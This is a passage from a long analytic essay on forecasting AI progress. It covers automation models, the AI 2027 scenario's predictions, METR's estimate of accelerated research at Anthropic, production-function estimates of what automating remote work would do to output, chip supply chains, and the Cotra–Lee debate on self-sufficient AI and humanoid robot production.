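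A rough calculation explains the 2032 date. Kwa starts with software efficiency growing 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. With inputs near the middle of their ranges, effective compute must grow roughly two-million-fold for automation to rise from about 37% in January 2026 to 99%. At a steady 13-fold a year, that would take until the autumn of 2031. The model's median is slightly later, so Kwa's date doesn't depend on a runaway feedback loop. The help from AI must roughly offset the slower growth in computing power and the increasing difficulty of research.

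The forecast depends most on β and v. Kwa found that 99% automation would come before 2036 unless both values were pessimistic. But the parameter ranges are guesses, and Kwa could not test the model on earlier years because AI did too little of the research before 2025.

### Progress compared with the AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project can also check its forecasts against events, because its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contained dated predictions. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later.

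For each prediction, the graders estimate how fast reality has moved compared with the AI 2027 scenario. If a measure took 16 months to reach a level it reaches in 12 months in the scenario, its pace is 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the overall pace at about 65% in February. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%. The scenario takes 21 months to get from April 2025 to full automation of coding at the start of 2027. At 75% of that pace it would take 28 months, until about the end of July 2027. At 70% it would take until October, and at 90% until March.

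The overall pace depends on how the graders combine the measures. In February, grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging them individually gave 75% and taking the median gave 84%. The scenario did worst on public awareness of AI, a measure that has little to do with how fast AI improves. The uplift estimate was also well behind, partly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's start. This matters more than a miss on a benchmark, because uplift is what makes progress accelerate during 2027 in the scenario.

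### The November revision

Then new evidence suggested that the acceleration had already begun. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved on a combined index of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices in the analysis, and was 1.4 when other developers' models were included. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

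In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its rate without AI's help. This put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

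A 1.7-fold speed-up in progress requires much more than a 1.7-fold speed-up in labour, because research also needs chips. In METR's simpler model, doubling the labour raises research output by only 27%, even with α at 0.35, the top of Kwa's range. Raising output 1.7-fold takes about 4.6 times the labour, which would require AI to do 78% of the work. In January, Kwa had put that share at 25% to 50%. The 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for coding in April is at least the right order of magnitude, but an uplift of 1.2x would speed up research by less than 7%. So either the estimate from METR's study of developers is now far too low for Anthropic, or something other than AI labour explains much of the acceleration.

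The updated forecast uses only simulations that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and their median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 makes the date later, because the speed-up grows more slowly in runs that meet both conditions. Simpler extrapolations of research taste, self-reported uplift and the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

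The simpler extrapolations deserve more weight than the filtered model. The model gave the evidence a chance of under 4%, so its structure may be wrong. If it is, the few runs that match the evidence are a poor guide to what comes next. The authors list possible reasons for the poor fit but reach no strong conclusion.

The underlying estimate is also uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3 or 3. If the figure is 1.4, as it was with all developers' models included, and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then AI is speeding up progress by only about a third. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers.

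Even so, METR had better access than any earlier outside study of this kind available to the forecasters, and others drew similar conclusions. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed it. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

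### Chips, data and retraining

Whether the acceleration compounds depends on what limits research once labour is plentiful. The model behind *AI 2027* counted labour but not the chips that experiments need. Adding them pushed the group's date for full coding automation back by about a year. The old model also assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, but faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Correcting this, along with a lower estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding, pushed the date back by about two more years.

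Chips used for experiments may also explain part of the acceleration METR saw at Anthropic. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute was not a large part of the cause, but experiment chips are separate, and *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) considers them a likely driver. If Tadepalli is right, some of the acceleration METR credited to AI came from spending more on experiments. A company can keep increasing that spending only as fast as it can get chips, whereas AI labour can grow each time the AI improves. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

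Each cycle takes at least as long as retraining, because a better algorithm makes the company's AI more capable only after the company has trained a model with it. If training and testing a model took three months, AI could benefit from its own discoveries at most four times a year, however quickly it made them. The August version of the forecasting model included this delay for the first time, which lowered its estimated chance of a very fast transition to superintelligence.

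The model includes data only through the assumption that it improves in step with algorithms. Lifland suspects that modelling data properly would make the dates somewhat later, at least in fields where AI-generated training data is hard to rely on. The correction is small for coding, because an AI can write programs, run them and learn from the failures, but it could be large for most other remote work.

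### From AI research to other people's jobs

The model tracks how good AI is at AI research and converts that into how good it is at everything else. The remote-work date depends on this conversion, which its authors call "very rough". In the simulation, going from the best AI researcher to an AI that matches top lawyers, architects and managers is more progress along the same scale, so a forecast can have SAR and TED-AI arriving in the same year.

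There is a reasonable argument for a short gap. Teaching an AI to do accountancy is a problem in AI research, and a system better than any human researcher should be good at solving it. It could build practice tasks for each profession, find methods that need fewer examples, and work on many professions at once. Companies also hold huge records of how remote workers do their jobs. On this view, automating the remaining professions would be a series of engineering projects, done by a very large and fast AI workforce.

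Tadepalli objects that the November evidence has no bearing on this argument. People who expect slow progress often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that the gains will carry over to other fields, because somebody still has to collect data in each one. METR measured only how fast Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks. Someone who thought in October that AI would stall before mastering other work had no reason to change their mind after reading METR's findings.

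AI's present strengths give the doubt some support. Greenblatt found that agents did far better than expected on software they could check easily, and much worse where they needed good ideas. AI research has plenty of work that is easy to check. A researcher can often find out within days whether a change to a training method helped, and can run the test again. But a lawyer may not learn for years whether a contract was well drafted, and a manager may never learn whether a different hire would have been better. More research ability doesn't make that feedback arrive sooner, although it might produce an AI that needs less of it, as people do when they become good lawyers after seeing fairly few contracts fail.

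Even the evidence on research taste comes from work that is easy to check. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with verifiable answers. When METR asked newer models to design evaluations, a task with no such answers, its researchers judged none of the results useful. An AI could therefore seem to be a superhuman researcher on the experiments a company finds easiest to score, and still lack the judgement that much office work requires.

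The forecasters handle the uncertainty with adjustments from outside the model. In August, Brendan Halstead gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and TED-AI, to allow for unforeseen delays. Halstead also capped the wait in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or not at all, with equal chances, because the model doesn't include the possibility that AI speeds up chip production. The wide range of caps shows how little the model can be used to determine the length of this step. A commenter on *Q1 2026 timelines update* expected the Automated Coder slightly sooner than Lifland did and TED-AI later. For someone with that view, a breakthrough in automated coding next year would bring the remote-work date forward by much less than a year.

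## What automating remote work alone would do to the economy

Suppose AI passes the remote-work threshold and firms give it all their remote work, while people still do everything physical. The economy would have almost unlimited remote work but no more builders, nurses or drivers than before. Estimates of the rise in total output range from about a tenth to more than tenfold. Most of that range comes from disagreement about how well extra remote work can make up for scarce physical work.

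### The production function

Economists often study such questions with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, a formula that turns two inputs into output:

Y = A × (a × R^ρ + (1 − a) × N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is total output, R is remote labour, N is non-remote labour, and A is the general level of technology. If we set A, R and N to 1 today, then Y is also 1, and the weight a is the share of income that remote work earns today. In the examples below, a is 0.35. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily the economy switches between the two kinds of work. If remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to non-remote work, firms use about σ% more of it relative to non-remote work.

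With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.35/R + 0.65/N)

Ten times as much remote labour raises output to 1/(0.035 + 0.65), or 1.46 times its current level. If remote labour, R, grows without limit, 0.35/R shrinks to zero and output approaches 1/0.65, or about 1.54, so even an infinite supply of programmers, lawyers and designers would make the economy only about 54% larger.

With σ at 2, ρ is 0.5 and the formula becomes

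Y = (0.35 × √R + 0.65 × √N)²

Ten times as much remote labour now raises output to about 3.1 times its starting level, and a hundred times as much raises it to about 17 times, with no ceiling on output as remote labour grows. The table also shows results for a lower and a higher elasticity.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the remote labour | Output with 100 times | Ceiling | Remote work's share of income at 10 times |
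|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.53 | 1.54 | 5% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 17 | none | 63% |
| 10 | 3.9 | 32 | none | 81% |

There is a ceiling only if σ is below 1, and then only more physical labour, from people or robots, can raise it. If 35% of workers do remote work and half of them move to physical jobs when AI replaces them, the physical workforce grows by 27%. With σ at 0.5, that raises the ceiling from 1.54 to 1.95. With σ at 0.2, the workers who moved would add more to output than the AI. In either case, retraining office workers for skilled trades such as electrical work would take years.

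### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* applies this formula to the United States. Epoch had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every task in a government database of occupations, and the model classed 34% of the tasks as remote. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. The formula's weight is a share of income, so 46% may be the better figure. Using it would raise the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 from 1.54 to 1.85.

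Epoch's pessimistic scenario uses an elasticity of 0.5 and its optimistic one uses 10. In both, remote labour grows by a factor of 100 to 1,000 and half the displaced workers move into physical jobs. Output roughly doubles in the pessimistic scenario and grows more than tenfold in the optimistic one, which Epoch considers more likely. Over a decade, a doubling would mean growth of about 7% a year, and a tenfold rise would mean more than 25%.

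The case for a high elasticity rests partly on the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between late 2019 and mid-2020. Fitting the formula to US data from 2008 onwards gave an elasticity of 12.9, which Epoch says to take with "a huge grain of salt". Epoch also looked at how easily skilled workers replace unskilled ones. A review of 682 estimates found that most lay between 1 and 3 and that, allowing for journals' preference for certain results, the true value was probably nearer 4.

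The pandemic evidence is weak. Accountants who began working from home went on doing the same work, which doesn't show that more accountants could make up for fewer bricklayers. Epoch acknowledges that the economy may have coped because many tasks were already suitable for remote work, and replies that automating them would then matter more. That is true, but with an elasticity of 0.5, even a weight of 0.6 on remote tasks limits output to 2.5 times its current level, well short of the tenfold estimate. The comparison of skilled and unskilled workers is also loose, since surgeons and electricians are skilled but can't work from home.

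### The case for a low elasticity

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between the tasks that make up production. Most estimates of the elasticity between machines and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower. They also note that the share of US business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power became vastly cheaper and more plentiful. With an elasticity above 1, that share should have risen.

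Economists call the scarce tasks "weak links" because they limit how fast output can grow. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The CES formula gives the same result with a weight of 0.5 and an elasticity of 0.2.

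Computers may be a poor guide to the effects of AI that can do all remote work. As Jones says, a computer can invert a matrix, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. AI past the remote-work threshold could make that decision too, which would remove many of the weak links that limited the gains from computers, but it still couldn't do physical work such as laying bricks.

The elasticity probably also changes as remote labour grows. At first, customers can switch to things that need little physical work, such as films, software and legal advice, and builders can use better plans to waste less labour. Once they have done so, better planning can't replace the physical work that remains. An economy that looks flexible when remote labour grows by a tenth might therefore look rigid when it grows a hundredfold. With an elasticity of 10, the formula implies that a thousandfold increase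 in remote labour and only a quarter more physical workers would raise output to roughly 300 times today's level, which is hard to believe. For increases this large, an elasticity below 1 seems the safer assumption, though nobody has directly measured the elasticity between remote and physical work.

People disagree about growth partly because they disagree about how soon AI will take over the remaining tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation follows its historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. Someone could accept that prediction and still think that automating remote work alone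 would raise growth much less.

### Automatable and automated

These calculations assume that firms actually use the AI. Kokotajlo distinguishes between an economy in which AI could do 99% of tasks and one in which it does them. He expects the gap between the two to last about a day for research inside an AI company, unless someone deliberately slows things down, because AI will already be doing much of the work by then. The gap would be longer in the wider economy because there won't be enough computing power, employers won't dismiss everyone at once, and many jobs are partly physical.

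A commenter replied that no business could change in a day, that complying with employment law alone would take about six months in most countries, and that a decade was more realistic. The commenter gave the example of conveyancing, the legal work of transferring property. Most of it is checking identities and reading documents, which language models can already do reasonably well, yet law firms still employ people for it.

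The delay from scarce computing power depends on how much each AI worker needs. An AI that only just passed the TED-AI job test would need every AI chip in the United States to fill a fifth of the country's remote jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, puts growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, with demand for chips still exceeding supply. If American capacity grew at that rate and the AI became no cheaper to run, it would take about one year to fill 95% of remote jobs, two and a half years to supply ten times today's remote labour, and four years to supply a hundred times as much as today.

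Epoch's article on remote work assumes that each digital worker needs far less computing power. It estimates that ten billion of them could run on about 250 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, or 40 per chip. At that rate, the AI chips Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to two million H100s, could run 80 million digital workers. Depending on how much computing power each worker needs, a shortage of chips could delay automation by several years or hardly at all.

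Partly physical jobs, such as building surveying, would cause a further delay, because employers would have to reorganise them before AI could take over their remote tasks. Epoch found that the five most important tasks can all be done remotely in only 13% of occupations, so many of the remote tasks AI could take over belong to jobs that still need a person on site.

Habit can delay a change even when the technology is ready. *Work from home, AI, and the labor market* (Davis 2024), a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, reports that Americans worked only 7.2% of paid days from home in 2019. Then the pandemic forced employers to try it, most people found they were more productive at home than they had expected, and home working never fell back to its old level. Davis also expects uncertainty about liability to slow AI's adoption. If an AI diagnosis harms a patient, the blame could fall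 on the doctor, the developer, the supplier of the training data or the insurer that required the tool.

### How long the diffusion gap might last

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a 50% chance that the diffusion gap lasts less than ten years and a 25% chance that it lasts less than three. If it lasts longer than ten, he thinks regulation will almost certainly be the reason. But he notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years, and that AI could prove itself first in jobs that need no official approval.

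Others expect a much shorter gap. Yafah Edelman, Epoch AI's head of data and trends, predicted on an Epoch AI podcast that people would use a new AI ability within a year or two, and possibly within months. An AI company can add the ability to an app that people already have. If established firms keep paying staff to pass on what the AI produces, a competitor can offer the same service for less. This argument is convincing for advertising or software, but less so for medicine or law, where a cheaper competitor may need a licence.

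AI will also keep improving during the gap. Alexander gives even odds that AI will clearly surpass the greatest human experts in most fields within four years of starting to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI therefore arrives before human-level AI has finished spreading. Past technologies are a poor guide to the later part of the gap, because superhuman AI could plan its own installation, which a personal computer in 1990 couldn't do.

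### More code but few extra releases

Software development shows how much the remaining human steps can limit output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

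| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work arriving at each stage and the human effort there. With that elasticity, if the two had equal weight at some stage and human effort stayed fixed, even unlimited incoming code would raise that stage's output by only 26%.

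People used the extra software even less than these figures suggest. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A growing share of them had almost no users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the apps are poor or people need time to discover them. Their data also leave out software that companies build for internal use, where much of the benefit could be.

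The steps that held back releases were reviewing code, testing it and deciding what to publish. These are all remote work, so an AI past the remote-work threshold could do them too. The study is therefore good evidence that output can barely rise even when AI does most of a process. It is much weaker evidence of how far physical work would limit output once AI could do the whole process, and the elasticity of 0.25 between code and human review shouldn't be used as the elasticity between remote and physical work.

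### Reading the threshold off economic data

GDP would be a poor way to tell when AI has reached the remote-work threshold. At an elasticity of 0.2, fully automating remote work would add only 11% to output. If adoption took ten years, that would be about one percentage point of extra growth a year, which economists could take years to distinguish from an ordinary boom. At an elasticity of 0.5, the gain would be about 4.4 points a year over the same ten years, but GDP would differ little between a tenfold and a thousandfold increase in remote labour.

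Employment figures can overstate or understate how much work AI can do. Firms may hire fewer juniors when AI can do only part of their work, or keep staff long after it can do all of it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks US payroll data and finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has shrunk by 3.8% a year since ChatGPT appeared. In the least exposed occupations, employment for this age group has grown by 2% a year. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations is still growing. Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the decline among young workers, and one study attributes a similar pattern in hiring to remote work.

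The Stanford lab also tracks twelve signs that AI is causing explosive growth. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two is the share of income going to owners of capital, which began rising long before modern AI. Productivity growth showed no break from its earlier trend. These results suggest that AI had not transformed the economy by spring 2026, but they are little help in judging how close AI was to the remote-work threshold.

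Revenue responds sooner, because customers pay for AI before its effects appear in GDP. The AI Futures Model uses revenue as one input. But revenue at the remote-work threshold depends heavily on the elasticity. If competition sets prices and remote labour grows tenfold, all remote work would earn about 7% of today's GDP at an elasticity of 0.5, and nearly twice today's GDP, or about 26 times as much, at an elasticity of 2. With a low elasticity, AI companies' revenue could fall as their systems became more capable and more plentiful.

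Forecasters who want an economic signal would do better to watch work done entirely on a computer, such as software development. If software releases and their use started growing as fast as the amount of code written, that would suggest AI had taken over the steps that still depend on people. This evidence would apply only to software, but it could appear years before any change in GDP.

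## What industry and supply chains require beyond remote work

An economy with unlimited remote work from AI would still need people to dig ore, build power stations and repair machines. The industrial thresholds mark how far AI has taken over this physical work. To predict when AI will reach them, forecasters must estimate how soon it could control robots well enough to replace manual workers, and how fast companies could build the robots, factories and power plants required.

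### Thresholds for producing AI

Cotra's grades of adequacy, parity and supremacy apply to AI production as well as to AI research. Parity can't come before adequacy, the point at which machines can produce at least a little without people. Until then, removing the people would stop all production, and removing the AI instead couldn't reduce output by more than that.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, with all the chips, factories and robots that support it, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This requires more than adequacy. Suppose robots working alone could make 500,000 chips a year in factories that make ten million with people. AI production would have reached adequacy, but if a tenth of the equipment broke each year in ways the robots couldn't repair, output would fall towards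 zero. A self-sufficient population would have to replace everything that wears out, find new materials when old sources run short, and protect itself from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. If people still maintained the power grid by hand and then died, an AI that could do the job might not have enough robots in place to take over. Cotra thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by a couple of years at most, because people in the industry are keen on new technology and AI companies could take over the work of any supplier that was slow to automate.

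### One chip, traced back to the mine

The table follows an AI chip from the data centre back to the ground.

| Step | Remote work | Work that needs hands | Unwritten know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Designing the building, monitoring the servers | Laying cables, replacing failed parts, repairing cooling | Little, since most procedures are standard |
| Power | Planning the grid, controlling plants | Building and repairing plants, lines and transformers | Judging the condition of ageing equipment |
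| Chip factory | Designing chips, analysing defects, adjusting settings | Installing, cleaning and repairing machines | A great deal, often about one particular machine |
| Lithography machines, which print the circuits | Designing optics and writing control software | Assembling, aligning and servicing | A great deal, held by very few firms |
| Chemicals and wafers | Designing processes, controlling the plant | Handling materials, maintaining pipes and furnaces | Keeping out tiny impurities |
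| Mines | Surveying, planning, driving some vehicles from a distance | Drilling, blasting, repairing machinery | Reading the ground at one site |
| Transport | Planning routes, doing customs paperwork | Loading, driving, repairing vehicles | Little, except for unusual loads |

Once AI can do remote work, it could take over design, planning and monitoring at every step. Every step also involves repair work, which is harder to automate than production because each breakdown may be different.

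Chip factories have the least room for error. According to You On AI Field Guide's *The Semiconductor Chokepoint*, making a chip from a bare wafer takes more than a thousand steps and about three months, and one particle of dust can ruin a wafer. If a thousand independent steps each succeeded 99.9% of the time, only 37% of chips would come out right. At 99.99%, about 90% would. Small adjustments operators have learned from experience can therefore determine whether a factory is worth running.

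The blogger dnhkng argues in *The Silicon Leash* that AI will remain dependent on people because of this know-how, the $20–40 billion cost of a leading factory, and the monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. These are good reasons to expect that nobody could build a second supply chain quickly, but weaker reasons to think that AI couldn't learn to run the existing one.

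### Why production might follow research

Cotra expects AI to automate production within a few years of automating research. The argument in Planned Obsolescence starts when AI matches human researchers at AI research, which would in effect give the field millions of researchers instead of thousands. They would develop AI that needs orders of magnitude less data to learn new skills, including controlling robots, mining ore and making semiconductors. The main tasks left would be to install the AI in enough places and build enough machines for it to control. Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI better than any expert at remote work could probably use human labour to build its first robots. It might then be running its own supply chain within a year or two.

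The step from research to physical skill is plausible, but some skills allow much faster practice than others. A robot can detect at once that it has dropped a part and try again. The full effect of a change early in chipmaking may not be clear until the chip is finished, up to three months later. AI could run many such trials in parallel and take measurements along the way, but if each trial depended on the result of the last, it could complete only about four a year.

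*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee in the magazine Asterisk, covers the other premises. Lee, who writes about self-driving cars and robotics, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%, and his median is 50 years. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years.

### Whether robots lack bodies or brains

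Cotra suspects that humanoid robots do little useful work today mainly because their AI is poor. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives some evidence for this in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He points out that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have operated on patients and built undersea structures by remote control. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, so clumsy hardware can evidently do skilled work when it is controlled well.

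Binder also argues that any AI able to do every remote job could operate a robot, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. That inference is too hasty. A mechanical engineer can design a gearbox without being able to fit one, and AI could pass a test covering 95% of remote jobs while failing those that need fast reactions. But operating a machine through a screen is itself remote work, so an AI that could do every remote job could do this too. Testing whether human operators can maintain a chip factory through today's robots would settle much of this disagreement. If they can, the robot hardware is good enough and only the AI is missing.

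Lee doubts that robots' bodies are good enough. The human hand has many touch sensors and can move precisely in many directions, while robots still struggle to pick something up without crushing it. Dancing is easier for robots because it is mostly a matter of physics. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that we lack even the sensors to record the signals behind human dexterity. Collier adds that other sensors might compensate, as lidar and radar do for self-driving cars. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines to have, say, bigger knobs.

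His objection about durability is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. But if it wore out after one week, it would cost about $179 an hour, six times the worker's wage. If a $1,000 repair each week kept it running, that would add only about $6 an hour. The robot's lifespan and repair costs therefore matter much more than its price.

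Lee's experience with simpler machines makes him cautious. Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels, already seemed to work well when he wrote about it six years before the debate. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, probably because they need maintenance and earn thin margins. Waymo's cars handled 99% of situations correctly a decade ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix. Cotra could reply that better AI would have fixed Waymo's errors sooner, but better AI would have done less for Starship's margins.

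Cotra also thinks self-sufficiency might come through tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, rather than through robots. Superintelligent AI could direct the laboratory work that leads to them. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades, and neither offers evidence that would narrow the estimate of how long it would take.

### Know-how and the reason to automate

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

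Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because replacing the workers who have it is profitable. Cotra also argues that a more intelligent AI could recover the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. The first reply is strong if automation happens gradually, with people still there to correct the AI. The second matters more for self-sufficiency, because there would always be some fault that nobody had seen before.

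Lee then questions the profit motive for replacing a chip factory's staff. Doing so would save their wages, but the factory might not run any faster. Cotra and Collier answer that the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and American factories lack trained staff. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects the shortage is of expertise, since machines probably do most of the routine work already. If he is right, AI could relieve the shortage by advising less experienced technicians, but factories would still need those technicians.

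Lee's doubts are most persuasive for the last few tasks in a job. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of the job with specialised machines and pay someone to do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it. Companies would earn little by replacing that last person, but self-sufficiency requires doing so at every step, including at obscure suppliers that few AI companies think about. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover the obscure steps, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from one broad set of training data. Lee would take fast growth in humanoid robots as a sign that she is right, because a specialised machine usually does any single task more cheaply.

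### Robots in 2026

By that measure, the evidence in 2026 is mixed. Factories have plenty of specialised robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts more than 600,000 installed in 2025 and forecasts 806,000 for 2029, which is steady growth of less than 10% a year.

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, from a tiny base. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts them at over 22,000 in the first half of the year. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts them lower, at 19,100, up from about 5,100 a year earlier. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a December report on Counterpoint's latest data, gives more than 16,000 for the third quarter.

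Most of these robots don't yet replace workers. The market-research firm IDC (2026) found in April that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, but "commercial" may include robots that greet shoppers. Eastmoney attributes most of the third quarter's growth to parks, shops and other public venues. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that most humanoids are still in laboratories and showrooms.

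Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but only a few thousand are working. It also examines the accounts of Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker. Agility earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026, sold no robots in that time, and had three at its main customer. A related company has ordered 1,000 robots for $300 million. If that price covers only the robots, each costs $300,000, ten times Binder's figure. Agility may be a poor guide to the industry, since Chinese firms make nearly all humanoids and sell some for far less.

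Robots are improving, though. Binder describes robots that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. These tasks are much easier than repairing a lithography machine, but the robots learned them with the same kind of large-scale training that worked for language, so better AI should help.

### How fast factories could make robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that ordinary people still run the factories and that robots don't yet help much to build more robots.

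Denain and Rivière first looked at earlier surges in demand. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. Growth in world production of the small drones used in Ukraine sped up less, from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. They then imagined a surge in demand at the end of 2027, when they expect output of humanoid robots to be about 200,000 a year. Growth at wartime rates would take output to 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030.

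Factories and parts would probably limit how fast humanoid robots can be made. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is achievable in China with unlimited money. Elsewhere a new plant usually takes two years or more, although converting an American car factory can take six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. Building those factories would take 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

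The estimate of floor space starts from Agility's factory, which has a target of 10,000 robots a year but was making only 150 to 500. Denain and Rivière discount the target by 40%, to 6,000. The resulting output per unit of floor space is close to what car factories achieve, so it is reasonable for a mature industry but probably optimistic for the first plants. If factories never made more than 500 robots a year in that space, they would need about 12 times as much room as estimated.

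The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million a year, enough for 500,000 robots if they all went to humanoids. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year. But their design has simple hands. If the dexterous hands Lee considers necessary tripled the number of reducers per robot, the same supply would be enough for only about 1.7–5 million.

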